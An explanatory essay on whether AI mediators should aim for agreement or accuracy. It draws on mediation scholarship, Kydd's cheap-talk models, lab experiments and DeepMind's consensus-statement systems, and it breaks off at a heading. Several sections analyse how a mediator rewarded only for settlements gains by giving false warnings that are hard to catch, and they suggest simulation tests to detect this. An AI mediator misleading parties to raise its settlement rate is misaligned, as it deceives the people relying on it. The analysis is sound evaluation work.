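# Should AI mediators between disputing parties aim for agreement or accuracy?

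## What mediators do, and what agreement and accuracy can mean

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps people in conflict reach their own settlement but has no power to impose one. Mediators work on divorces, workplace quarrels, small claims, labor negotiations, and public disputes over dams and power plants. Mediators have traditionally been people, but in recent years researchers have also used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as mediators. Some of these AI mediators write a statement that a divided group might accept. Others step into a quarrel between two people or guide a live group discussion.

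Most people who build AI mediators judge them by whether the disputants end up agreeing. But people can agree on something false, or sign terms they would have refused with better information, so aiming for agreement is different from aiming for accuracy. The choice between them is confusing because both words can mean several things.

### One dispute, two mediators

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares human and AI mediators in a staged dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it online for a sick nephew and believes the wrong jersey came. The seller refuses a refund and says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the reviews, and whether anyone apologizes.

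One kind of mediator looks for terms both parties will accept. In an exchange that Hale and Gratch reproduce, a human mediator asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller would, if the buyer also took down the review and apologized. The buyer accepted the return but wanted the seller's review taken down too, and would not apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then lost patience, and the buyer walked away. They had agreed on the return and the refund, but not on the reviews and the apology, which depended largely on whose mistake it had been.

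A mediator who put accuracy first would have started by asking what the listing said on the day of the order and what came in the box. If the listing described the jersey that arrived, the buyer has little ground for calling the seller dishonest. If it described a different one, the seller's reason for refusing a refund no longer holds. If a reasonable person could have read it either way, neither of them is lying, which may be the most useful thing they could learn. But establishing the facts doesn't settle the dispute. The seller may concede the point and still refuse to pay, and whoever the findings go against may decide that the mediator has taken sides.

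Hale and Gratch had their mediators work in the first way. They gave the mediators five reasons to step in: escalating conflict, impasse, miscommunication, unreasonable demands, and a request from one of the parties. They did not include doubt about the facts as a reason, or instruct the mediators to ask for the listing. They also told the AI version to act "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement."

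### Forms and styles of mediation

Joseph Stulberg, a mediation scholar then at Baruch College in New York, defined mediation in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) as a voluntary procedure in which an impartial, neutral person, invited or accepted by the parties to a dispute, helps them identify the issues they share and then work out solutions acceptable to them. Because the procedure is voluntary, a party who dislikes the terms can leave.

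By contrast, the parties authorize an arbitrator to make a final and binding ruling. In the jersey case, an arbitrator would read the listing, hear both stories and order a refund or refuse one. Some court programs let the same person mediate first and arbitrate if mediation fails, which gives the parties a reason to be careful about what they admit during mediation. A facilitator has a lighter role than either, guiding a group's discussion without proposing the outcome.

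Mediators also differ in whether they keep the parties in one room. In caucus mediation, the mediator talks with each party privately and carries proposals between them. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, 13 of whom described using private meetings. Small-claims and workplace mediators mostly hold joint sessions, while those who handle divorces and business disputes more often separate the parties. A private meeting lets a mediator ask questions that would be embarrassing in front of the other side, such as one interviewee's example, "Could you actually pay this?"

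In private meetings, the mediator also learns things from each party that the other may not know. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued jointly by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, require a party's consent before a mediator passes on what that party disclosed in private. So a mediator can know a fact that would correct one side's mistaken belief and still have to withhold it.

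The best-known account of mediators' styles is a grid by the law professor Leonard Riskin. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) places mediators along two axes. The first runs from a narrow to a broad definition of the problem. A narrow definition might cover only a disputed refund, while a broad one would include how the two parties treat each other and what each needs. The second axis runs from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and find their own terms. An evaluative mediator also judges the merits and suggests terms, for instance by telling the buyer that a small-claims court would probably side with the seller and that getting half the price back would be a good result.

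Riskin later became unhappy with his own labels. In *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003), he replaced "evaluative" and "facilitative" with "directive" and "elicitive," because a mediator can push people toward an outcome without assessing their case. He also proposed asking how much influence the mediator and the parties each have over particular decisions about substance and procedure. The revision suits the jersey case better, because a mediator who asks to see the listing is directing the procedure without necessarily taking a view on who should pay.

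Some mediation scholars would not call the evaluative style mediation. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to the grid, argues for this view but accepts that processes mixing evaluation and facilitation can be useful under another name. Garcia Ayala and colleagues found that, in practice, mediators generally avoid prescribing solutions, but that those in business and small-claims work are more directive because of their ties to courts.

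### Kinds of agreement, kinds of accuracy

The most familiar kind of agreement is a signed settlement. A signature shows little more than that each party preferred the terms to walking away. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981), Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning at MIT, described how a powerful party can hold out for what it wants until the weaker ones see that they must accept a small gain or get nothing. Everyone then signs, he wrote, "with unequal degrees of enthusiasm."

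People can also agree by endorsing a text. Endorsement is how strongly someone says they agree with a statement, usually on a seven-point scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts common-ground statements for groups, is designed to raise endorsement. Endorsing a statement commits people to little. The buyer and the seller could both give the highest rating to "online listings should be clear" and be no closer to a refund.

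The parties can also come to believe the same thing. The legal scholar Lon Fuller, whom Stulberg quotes, thought that mediation at its best gives people "a new and shared perception of their relationship." Shared belief is the most demanding of these kinds of agreement, and the others don't require it. The buyer can take the refund, sign, and go on thinking the seller is a cheat. A shared belief can also be false, since the two might make peace by blaming the website for an error it never made.

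Accuracy can also mean different things. Factual accuracy means that what the mediator says, or what the parties settle on, is true. Fidelity means that the mediator correctly reports what each party thinks and wants. Stulberg made fidelity part of the mediator's job, describing the mediator as a translator who must put each proposal in words that are faithful to the party's aims and that the listener will be willing to hear. In his example, an angry neighbor demands that the "young hoodlum" next door not play his stereo between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The mediator conveys this as an offer that the youth may play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. The mediator keeps the hours the same but leaves out the neighbor's contempt. Whether that omission reduces fidelity depends on whether the youth needed to know about the contempt.

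Parties can also misjudge their options if the talks fail. The jersey buyer might complain to the platform, go to small-claims court, or keep the jersey and leave the review up. *Getting to Yes* (1981), Fisher and Ury's negotiation manual, calls the strongest such option a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A party that misjudges it will accept too little or hold out for too much. Stulberg's mediator also corrects some of these mistakes. As an "agent of reality," the mediator tells a party candidly that the other side will not or cannot give what it is asking for, without arguing that the party is wrong to want it.

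These forms of accuracy can conflict. Suppose the listing was correct but the buyer still insists the seller lied. An AI mediator that accurately reports the buyer's view will repeat a false claim. If it quietly corrects the claim, it gets the facts right but misreports the buyer's view.

### Which disputes have a right answer

Disputes about facts have a correct answer. The listing either described the jersey that arrived or it didn't. If the seller has edited the page and nobody kept a copy, it may be impossible to find out which. A half refund can then be a sensible way to share the risk of not knowing, but it isn't evidence that the listing was half right.

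In disputes about interests, by contrast, the parties want things that compete, and no single settlement is correct, but some settlements are worse than others for everyone. One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed told the textbook story of two people who both want an orange. One needs the pulp and the other the rind, so cutting it in half gives each of them half of what they could have had. They lose joint gains, the total value of a settlement to all parties, each measured by that party's own priorities. In the jersey dispute, if the buyer cares mainly about the money and the seller mainly about the bad review, trading one for the other is better for both than splitting the difference on each. To see this, a mediator needs to know what each party wants, so fidelity matters even where the listing doesn't. Once the parties have found the trades that help both of them, they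 still have to bargain over how to divide the rest, which no inquiry can settle.

Accuracy is harder to judge in disputes about values, such as whether a seller owes an apology for a listing that was accurate but easy to misread, or whether an undammed river is worth more than a city's water supply. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers, and a mediator has no document to check. A mediator can still be right or wrong about what each side believes and why.

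Most serious disputes mix all of these. Susskind sorted environmental conflicts into disputes over fixed resources such as coastal land, public spending priorities, and environmental quality standards. Experts are supposed to set standards from the best scientific evidence, but he pointed out that every standard also involves a decision about how much risk to accept and who will bear the costs. He concluded that mediators should help the two sides develop technical analyses that both trust. That seems broadly right. A mediator who treats such a dispute as purely technical lets someone's values shape the answer without acknowledgment, while treating it as purely a clash of values leaves checkable claims about pollution unchecked.

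### What the mediator answers for

Susskind and Stulberg disagreed about whether a mediator is responsible for the result. Susskind observed that a labor mediator has done a good job if both sides are pleased and the agreement lasts, but he thought this test too narrow for environmental disputes. There, the signatories can be delighted with a settlement that misses joint gains, harms people who took no part in the talks, burdens future generations or sets a bad precedent. Mediation let the Brayton Point power plant in Massachusetts switch from oil to coal, which he thought might worsen acid rain across the Northeast. The agreement in the Foothills dispute over Denver's water might one day cause severe shortages for residents, and the water users and ratepayers had no chance to choose a representative. The mediators in his cases mainly sought terms that the negotiators would accept, and he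 could not tell from the record whether any of them would have stopped the talks to protect an outsider.

In place of the labor test he proposed seven, which he adapted from the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher:

- The community sees the result as fair.
- It reconciles the parties' interests well.
- It is consistent with principles behind existing practice.
- It sets a good precedent.
- The parties reach it quickly and cheaply.
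- The process improves their relationship.
- They accept the terms willingly.

Agreement is the last of many items on the list. Susskind added that the second test requires a neutral observer, as well as the parties, to be satisfied that the parties have found the joint gains. He wanted mediators to know the technical subject, to stay out of disputes where power is too unequal, and to withdraw if a party sought terms that were unjust to someone else, present or absent. He admitted that mediators who did all this might no longer appear neutral and might lose the parties' trust.

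Stulberg rejected the idea that a mediator should be committed to a good outcome. His most practical argument was that parties would tell such a mediator less. The mediator in the Foothills case was Timothy Wirth, a congressman who had publicly favored one party's position before he stepped in. Stulberg argued that a party might hide its internal divisions from someone like Wirth, or the fallback terms it could accept, for fear of weakening its position. If he is right, a mediator who is committed to a good outcome is worse placed to find one, because they learn less about what the parties want.

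Stulberg also doubted that anybody could do what Susskind asked. A mediator cannot speak for absent parties without knowing who they are or what they would have wanted. To guarantee that a settlement captures all the joint gains, the mediator would have to consider every possible technical solution and weigh the preferences of everyone affected. Stulberg also questioned the mediator's authority to block a deal that the parties want. He argued that if mediation protects the public badly, the public should use some other procedure, and that asking the mediator to guard the public's interests turns mediation into something closer to arbitration.

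The objection about difficulty seems weaker than the one about authority. A mediator can notice that a proposed settlement wastes something without knowing the best possible one, and can notice that the ratepayers are missing without listing every absent party. Language models also make the work easier, since a model can draft twenty alternative settlements in minutes. But none of this shows that anyone authorized the model to reject the settlement the parties chose.

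Stulberg and Susskind disagreed less about the hardest cases than it seems. Stulberg considered an employer and a union who agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. His mediator presses them on whether the policy is legal, whether they would accept its principle as a general rule, whether their own members and the authorities will let it stand, and whether it serves their long-term interests. If they persist, the mediator may withdraw as a matter of personal conscience, whereas Susskind considers withdrawing from an unjust deal part of the mediator's job.

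The profession's written rules are closer to Stulberg's view. The Model Standards require mediators to respect self-determination, meaning that each party comes to a voluntary decision through "free and informed choices," and not to undermine it to raise settlement rates. A party who understands an offer and rejects it has also exercised self-determination. The 1994 *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* had the mediator promoting "voluntary agreement." In 2005 the associations changed this to voluntary decision making, and said that mediation helps parties reach mutually satisfactory agreements "when desired." The associations also advise mediators against fees that depend on the result, whereas Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the disputants made a deal.

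The word "informed" gives accuracy a modest place in this scheme. Mediators must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, and they should promote honesty among the participants, but they have no duty to find out what is true. The associations accept that a mediator cannot personally ensure that a choice is informed. They ask only that, where appropriate, the mediator tell the parties that consulting other professionals is important. In the jersey case, a mediator could follow all these rules without ever looking at the listing.

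Another view is that the mediator's task is to produce an accurate map of the disagreement, whether or not the parties resolve it. In the jersey case, the map would show that both parties accept a return and a refund, but read the listing differently and disagree about whether an honest mistake calls for an apology. Parts of this idea are already in use. Some of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed chart the issues and interests so that everyone can see the points of contention. Pol.is, an online platform for public consultation, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and shows where the groups agree and disagree.

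A map of the disagreement can be right or wrong even when the underlying question has no right answer, and a mediator who is aiming for one has no reason to hide the disagreement behind vague words. A map also helps whoever has to decide next. Susskind suggested that judges could insist on mediation, or at least joint fact-finding, before a formal challenge to a government decision, because it would narrow the issues for the court. But the buyer came for a refund, which a map doesn't provide. Susskind also warned that failing to agree may do little harm to the main parties and a great deal to other groups. Many working mediators measure success by something other than settlement or accuracy. Those in the interviews spoke of a civil conversation, or of two people being able to return to a pleasant or at least neutral relationship.

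### Whether mediators can be neutral

Stulberg's defense and much of the Model Standards assume that a mediator can be neutral. Carol Izumi, a law professor, argued in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010) that this is partly an illusion. She drew on psychological research into unconscious associations, including associations about race. A mediator may intend to treat both parties alike and still find one of them more credible, or more unreasonable, for reasons the mediator would reject if aware of them. The Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" and require a mediator who cannot be impartial to withdraw, but mediators won't withdraw over a bias they haven't noticed.

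By neutrality, Stulberg meant that the mediator has no stake in the outcome. He thought it was a mistake to see even the procedural role as passive, and he expected the mediator's mere presence to change how the parties behave. His definition answers the objection that mediators influence disputes, but not Izumi's objection, because a mediator with nothing to gain can still misjudge one side. It is less certain how much unconscious associations shape an actual mediation than that they exist.

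Her argument does not clearly help Susskind, because his mediator has more discretion and so more room for bias to do damage. But it does support his demand that someone else check the mediator's work. Telling an AI mediator to act neutral is no evidence that it will, but its builders can test it in a way nobody can test a person. They can give it the same jersey dispute a thousand times, change only the names, and compare what it tells each side.

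## Formal theory: why a mediator who wants only a settlement may not be believed

Suppose the mediator in the jersey dispute tells the buyer in private that the seller will go to court before refunding more than half the price. If that is true, the buyer should probably take half. But the buyer knows that the mediator wants a settlement, and the warning helps produce one whether or not it is true. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, describes fairly exactly when the buyer should believe the mediator.

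### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and affects the outcome only by changing what the listener believes. How far to trust it depends on what the speaker would gain from a false message. Two friends choosing a place to meet gain nothing by misleading each other, but bargainers do. A seller who would give in tomorrow and a seller who would never give in both do better if the buyer expects them to hold out. Both therefore say they will, and the buyer learns nothing from hearing it. A seller who has already hired a lawyer is more convincing, because one who meant to give in would probably not have spent the money.

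In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to mediators in international conflicts. Carrying messages between the parties doesn't solve the problem, because if the mediator believed whatever each party said, and the other party believed the mediator, each would bluff to the mediator instead. So Kydd considered a mediator with its own information, gathered from research, third parties or, if the mediator is a great power, spies, and asked when it would pass that information on truthfully.

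### A mediator with its own information

In the model, two sides dispute something they could divide, such as territory. Side 1 would rather keep things as they are than fight. Side 2 might fight to change them, depending on how damaging it would find a war, which only side 2 knows. The mediator receives an imperfect signal about this and tells side 1 whether side 2 seems ready to fight. Side 1 then makes a single offer, and side 2 either accepts or goes to war. If side 1 knew how damaging side 2 would find a war, it would offer just enough to avoid one. Because it doesn't, it has to choose between a generous offer that side 2 will surely accept and a smaller one that side 2 might refuse.

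Like the two sides, the mediator is worse off if there is a war. It may also care how they divide the territory, and Kydd calls it biased toward the side it wants to get more. An unbiased mediator, in his sense, doesn't care who gets what and only wants to avoid a war. Hale and Gratch's human mediators had much the same incentive, since they earned a bonus only if the disputants settled.

An unbiased mediator who wants only a settlement always has a reason to say that side 2 is ready to fight, because side 1 will then offer more and the risk of war falls. If the mediator's information suggests that side 2 would back down, an honest report leads side 1 to offer less, and the risk rises. So the mediator gives the same warning whatever it believes. Side 1 can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

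A mediator who leans toward side 1 wants side 1 to give up as little as it safely can, so side 1 has grounds to believe that mediator when it says a concession is necessary. But a mediator who cared about side 1's share much more than side 1 does would hide a real danger of war to prevent a concession. In the example Kydd uses for his diagrams, mild sympathy wouldn't be enough. His formulas imply that the mediator is credible there only if the weight it puts on side 1's share is between about 0.78 and 1.38, where 1 means that its preferences match side 1's exactly.

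Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In the first, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982, and the United States tried to mediate. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if the talks failed. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Britain did fight, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give the warning even if he had thought Britain would back down.

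In 1999 NATO was bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade for talks with Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd argues that the warning was credible because Russia was known to side with Serbia and would not have urged a concession it thought unnecessary. A longer working paper, *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), adds that NATO wanted a mediator biased against itself, because only such a mediator could convince Milosevic that NATO was serious. Kydd suggests that even a side with something to hide may accept a hostile mediator if others would take a refusal as a sign of weakness.

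These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it. Neither mediator was neutral, so the cases don't show how a neutral one would have fared. Milosevic had also been under bombardment for about three months, and he may have learned more about NATO's resolve from that than from the Russians. Kydd himself mentions a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

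### A worked example

The numbers in this example are not Kydd's. A and B have 100 to divide, and A makes one offer. With probability 0.4, B is tough and will reject 30 but accept 60. Otherwise B is weak and will accept either. If the talks fail, A gets 20. The mediator's information about B is right 80% of the time.

If A offers 60, B accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 30, A keeps 70 when B is weak and gets 20 when B is tough. Let *t* be the probability, in A's view, that B is tough. An offer of 30 is then worth 70(1 − *t*) + 20*t* = 70 − 50*t* to A on average. This equals 40 when *t* is 0.6, so A should offer 60 if *t* is above 0.6 and 30 if it is below. Without a mediator, *t* is 0.4, so A offers 30 and the talks fail whenever B is tough, which is 40% of the time.

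Now suppose the mediator reports honestly and A believes it. The mediator reports "tough" 44% of the time, correctly in 32% of all cases and wrongly in 12%. After a report of "tough," A puts the chance that B is tough at 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and offers 60. After a report of "weak," A puts that chance at 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, and offers 30. The talks fail only when B is tough and the mediator reports "weak," which happens 8% of the time.

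A mediator who cares only about settlement won't report honestly. When its information suggests that B is weak, an honest report leads to an offer of 30 and a one-in-seven chance of failure. Saying "tough" leads to an offer of 60 and no chance of failure, if A believes it. So the mediator says "tough" every time, and A learns nothing from the report. A still puts the chance that B is tough at 0.4 and offers 30, and the talks fail 40% of the time, more often than they would with an honest mediator.

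A mediator who shares A's interests has no such temptation, because an honest report leads A to the offer the mediator would choose on A's behalf. If the information suggests that B is weak, offering 30 earns A about 63 on average, compared with 40 from offering 60. If it suggests that B is tough, offering 30 earns only about 34, so 60 is the better offer.

| Mediator | A's offer | Talks fail | A's average result |
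|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40% | 50 |
| Honest, and A believes it | 60 after "tough," 30 after "weak" | 8% | 52.8 |
| Always says "tough," and A ignores it | 30 | 40% | 50 |
| Always says "tough," and A believes it | 60 | 0% | 40 |

The last case matters most for AI because Kydd assumes that the parties know what the mediator wants, while people who use an AI mediator may not know what its developers trained it to do. If A wrongly trusts a mediator that always says "tough," every negotiation ends in a settlement and A does worse than with no mediator. A perfect settlement rate could therefore mean that the mediator is misleading one of the parties. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding about any real system.

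Honest reports don't always produce more settlements, either. Suppose A knows only that B has a 0.7 probability of being tough. Without a mediator, A would offer 60 and the talks would never fail. An honest mediator would sometimes mistake a tough B for a weak one. A would then offer 30 and B would refuse, so the talks would fail 14% of the time. A would still get more on average, about 44 instead of 40.

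Something similar can happen in Kydd's model. With the numbers from his diagrams, side 1 faces a 12.5% risk of war without a mediator. An honest mediator lowers the risk to 5% when it signals that side 2 is ready to fight and raises it to 20% when it signals the opposite. The two signals are equally likely, so the average is still 12.5%. Kydd concludes that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict, but his formulas give that result only for some starting beliefs.

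### Getting the parties to tell the truth

Many mediators have little information and have to ask the parties for it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules under which self-interested people do best by being honest. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) used it to work out the best rule for a mediator who talks to each side in private, cannot enforce anything, and wants to make war as unlikely as possible. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turned this into a game with simple numbers.

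Two players have 100 to share. Each is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the player knows which. If they fight, the 100 shrinks to 70. Equally matched players get 35 each, while a strong player takes all 70 from a weak one. Each tells the mediator "strong" or "weak," truthfully or not, and the mediator follows this rule:

- If both say "weak," it proposes 50 each.
- If one says "strong" and the other "weak," it proposes 70 to 30 in favor of the strong player five times in eight, and 50 each otherwise.
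- If both say "strong," it proposes 50 each half the time. The other half of the time it quits, and they fight.

The rule works because the mediator sometimes quits. If everyone else is honest, a weak player averages 43.75 whether they admit weakness or claim to be strong. The lie brings better offers against weak opponents, but against a strong opponent there is an even chance that the mediator will quit and the weak player will lose everything. If the mediator never quit, the lie would average 56.25, so every weak player would tell it and the mediator would learn nothing. Under the rule, players who are all honest and accept every proposal reach peace seven times in eight.

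The mediator must also withhold some of what it learns. A strong player who knew that the opponent was weak would refuse 50 and fight for 70. Under the rule, a strong player offered 50 can't tell whether the opponent is weak or is equally strong and so would be bad to fight, and therefore has no reason to refuse. The mediator says nothing false, but it deliberately leaves a party uncertain about a fact that the party wants to know. Hörner and colleagues showed that a mediator using this method can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a decision.

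All of this depends on the mediator's willingness to quit. When both players say "strong," a mediator who believes them knows that both would accept 50, since fighting would bring each only 35. A mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose that split every time, and players who foresee this will lie. Kydd had already raised this objection in a footnote, complaining that the mediator in such models is "really an automaton." He argued that a real mediator who wants to prevent conflict could not credibly promise to let one happen. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment a mediator may do no better than direct talks, though they argue that real mediators and disputants recognize its value. Casella and colleagues think professionals with long-term reputations to protect can make such a commitment.

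### Whether a program could commit

A computer program runs automatically, so it might reliably follow a rule that a human mediator would be tempted to break. Casella and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ran twelve sessions of twelve people each in a laboratory at Columbia University. The participants, mostly students, played the game in three ways, talking directly to each other, through a human mediator drawn from the group, and through a computer that followed the rule above. The rule stayed on a screen in front of everyone.

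People were more honest with the computer. When strong and weak players were equally common, weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the computer, 38% to a human mediator and 31% to each other. But players made peace about as often with the computer (55% of the time) as when they talked directly (57%), far below the 87.5% that the theory allows. They made peace 50% of the time with human mediators, although these were untrained students with no reputation to protect. The pattern was much the same in a second version of the game with fewer strong players.

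The computer kept its commitment, so the trouble came from how the players responded. Some weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer quit more often. Strong players who had told the truth also refused more than a third of the even splits it proposed. This was partly reasonable, because the rule leaves an honest strong player exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, and fighting becomes the better choice if that player expects even a little lying. Because the rule works only if everyone expects everyone else to be honest, it is a poor guide to real disputes.

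The computer in this experiment only looked up proposals in a short table, so applying the result to a language model takes several steps of inference. A published instruction such as "quit half the time when both parties claim to be strong" is a weaker commitment than a table, because nobody can tell from a model's weights that the model will obey. Developers could let the model handle the conversation and leave the decision to quit to a few lines of ordinary code, which both parties' lawyers could check. But for quitting to be a threat, the operator would have to be unable to override the code, and the parties unable to restart the session or go straight to another mediator. Operators who advertise their settlement rates may also be reluctant to deploy a mediator that sometimes quits when it could have reached a settlement.

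Letting the parties inspect the mediator's objective makes its reports more believable when the objective rewards honesty, for example by penalizing the mediator for overstating how firm the other side is. If the parties instead find that developers rewarded the system for settlements, they have reason to discount its warnings.

### The cost of getting caught

Human mediators usually expect consequences if they lie. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds a penalty for lying to Kydd's model, equal to the size of the lie multiplied by the chance that someone exposes it. If that chance is high enough, even a mediator who cares only about peace will tell the truth. The more the mediator wants to avoid war, the higher the chance has to be, and small lies remain more tempting than large ones.

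In the worked example, when the settlement-seeking mediator's information suggests that B is weak, lying lets the mediator avoid a one-in-seven chance of failure. If exposure would hurt it as much as a failed negotiation, the parties need to catch the lie more than one time in seven to deter it. A much smaller chance of detection is enough if exposure would end the mediator's career.

Crescenzi and colleagues expect democracies to be more honest mediators because a free press can embarrass a government that deceives. They studied disputes over territory, sea areas and rivers in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001. Mediation was more common and more successful when the potential mediator was a democracy, when more of the world was democratic, and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organizations. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect, because democracies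 differ from other governments in many ways besides having a free press.

A false warning can also be very hard to catch. If the mediator tells A that B is tough, A offers 60 and B accepts, nobody finds out that B would have taken 30. The opposite lie, telling A that a tough B is weak, tends to come to light when the talks collapse. So reputation alone may discourage lies that prevent settlements more than lies that produce them. Developers could look for false warnings from an AI mediator by running it on simulated disputes in which they know the least B would accept, then comparing what it learns in B's private session with what it tells A.

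### When the parties don't trust each other

Sometimes a party is unsure whether the other side will keep its word, rather than how hard it will bargain. Suppose the jersey buyer agrees to return the jersey and the seller agrees to refund the money, but each worries that they will follow through and the other won't. A mediator who knows something about their past dealings could vouch for each to the other.

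In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) found that a mediator biased toward one side fails to build trust. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier version, sets out the reasoning in detail. Some people would rather complete an exchange than cheat a partner who performs, and others would rather cheat. A mediator who favors the seller will vouch for a dishonest seller because it wants the seller to come out ahead, and the buyer knows this. A mediator with no favorite also fails if it only wants the exchange to happen, because it will vouch for everyone to make each party more likely to perform.

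The parties can believe a mediator who would rather see no exchange than see either of them cheated. Kydd calls this exploitation aversion. In a war, it means the mediator wants a moderate settlement for its own sake and is not too averse to renewed fighting. The two models differ on bias, but in both the parties have no reason to believe a mediator who wants only a deal, whether the question is how hard the other side will fight or whether it will keep its promises.

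Part of the disagreement about bias comes from different definitions of "neutral". Kydd notes that Robert Rauchhaus, using a model similar to Kydd's from 2003, found that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve. But Rauchhaus called a mediator neutral if its preferred outcome lay between the settlements on offer, while Kydd in 2003 had meant one with no preferred outcome. The mediator who cares about a fair result, whom Susskind defended and Stulberg distrusted, looks more like Rauchhaus's neutral mediator than Kydd's.

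A mediator who expects more work has another reason to be honest. In the repeated version of the trust model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats. Even a mediator with a limited bias, or with no interest beyond the deal, may therefore tell the truth to protect future business. Kydd gives the example of private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of which merchants had broken their contracts and depended on a reputation for honesty. He contrasts them with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain a great deal from a settlement between the Israelis and Palestinians and had little reason to expect another such chance. Again by inference, a company whose AI handles thousands of small disputes is closer to the judges, provided that users can learn how often the people it vouched for kept their word.

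### Evidence from wars

Statistical evidence on biased mediators gives Kydd's 2003 argument some support. He cites Patrick Regan's study of civil wars, in which neutral outside interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's analysis of international crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a state that challenged the existing order did worse if it was allied with the mediator, as one would expect if mediators succeed by getting concessions from their friends. Kydd later drew on Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston's study of 364 mediation efforts after 1945, in which mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to be more successful.

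None of this evidence isolates the effect of honest information. Many of the mediators in Gelpi's data were great powers, and Kydd admits they may have moved their allies with rewards and threats. Such pressure can produce a settlement without making anyone better informed, and that settlement may not last. Interventions are also a broader category than mediation. Kydd also cites Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator, but it doesn't show whether a biased or a neutral mediator would have done better.

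Selection is a further problem because, as Crescenzi and colleagues point out, mediators choose which conflicts to enter and disputants choose whom to accept. The conflicts that get a mediator may therefore already be the ones most likely to end in a deal. A biased mediator may look more effective than a neutral one because it joins only when its ally is ready to concede, or because the neutral one takes the cases nobody else wants. To separate these selection effects from the mediator's own effect, researchers would need records of what mediators knew and what they told each side, which governments seldom release.

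## Experiments in which a model writes a statement for the group to endorse

In these experiments, a small group disagrees about a public question, such as whether to ban smoking in the home, and a language model writes one statement for everyone to endorse. This task is simpler than ending a war, so researchers can record everything the model reads and writes. They can also repeat it with thousands of people, because nobody has to pay, apologize or carry out any terms. The mediator's aim is unusually easy to see, because developers have to measure agreement as a number and train the model to raise it.

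### The first system

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described an early system they built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They started from the language model Chinchilla and recruited 3,211 people in the UK, whom they put into groups of four or five. Each person wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. The model drafted statements from these paragraphs, and the same people rated how much they agreed with each draft and how well written it was.

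The researchers retrained the drafting model on statements that people had rated as well written. They used the agreement ratings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much a person would agree with a draft, given the question and that person's opinion. The finished system wrote 16 drafts, predicted every member's score for each one, combined the scores and showed the group the draft with the best combined score.

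Bakker and colleagues contrasted their task, in which only the group's agreement counted, with training a model to summarize an article or cite its sources, where a text outside the group determines whether the output is right. They told participants, "please do not look up other information or text online." They warned that they had not trained the model for factual accuracy, so its statements might contain false information, although the ones they reviewed by hand were broadly accurate.

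The system did raise agreement. In the main test, about half of the questions had at least one dissenter at the start. On those questions, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with 40.8% of the time. The original Chinchilla, given instructions but no further training, did so 33.8% of the time. Most of the success came from having a fluent model write a compromise, and the further training added about seven percentage points.

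The statements also reflected what particular people had written. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person agreed with the statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions the model had used. Both sets of people rated the writing almost the same. This is some evidence that the statements were faithful to the opinions the model was given, since the excluded people would have agreed just as much with a statement that would appeal to anyone.

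One discussion of smoking in the home shows that a group can still endorse a statement that does not fully reflect its members' views. One of the group's four members wanted a ban because smoking burdens the health service. The other three opposed a general ban, but two of them singled out children, and one of those two wanted a ban around children. The system's statement supported a ban in public places and opposed one in the home, which it called a private space. The three opponents agreed, two of them strongly, and the fourth member somewhat disagreed. A version of the system without the reward model had proposed a ban in homes where children were present, to protect them from passive smoking. One member agreed with that statement, two were neutral and one disagreed. The more popular statement left out children and the harm from passive smoking, which was the only claim about health in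 either statement.

### How the Habermas Machine works

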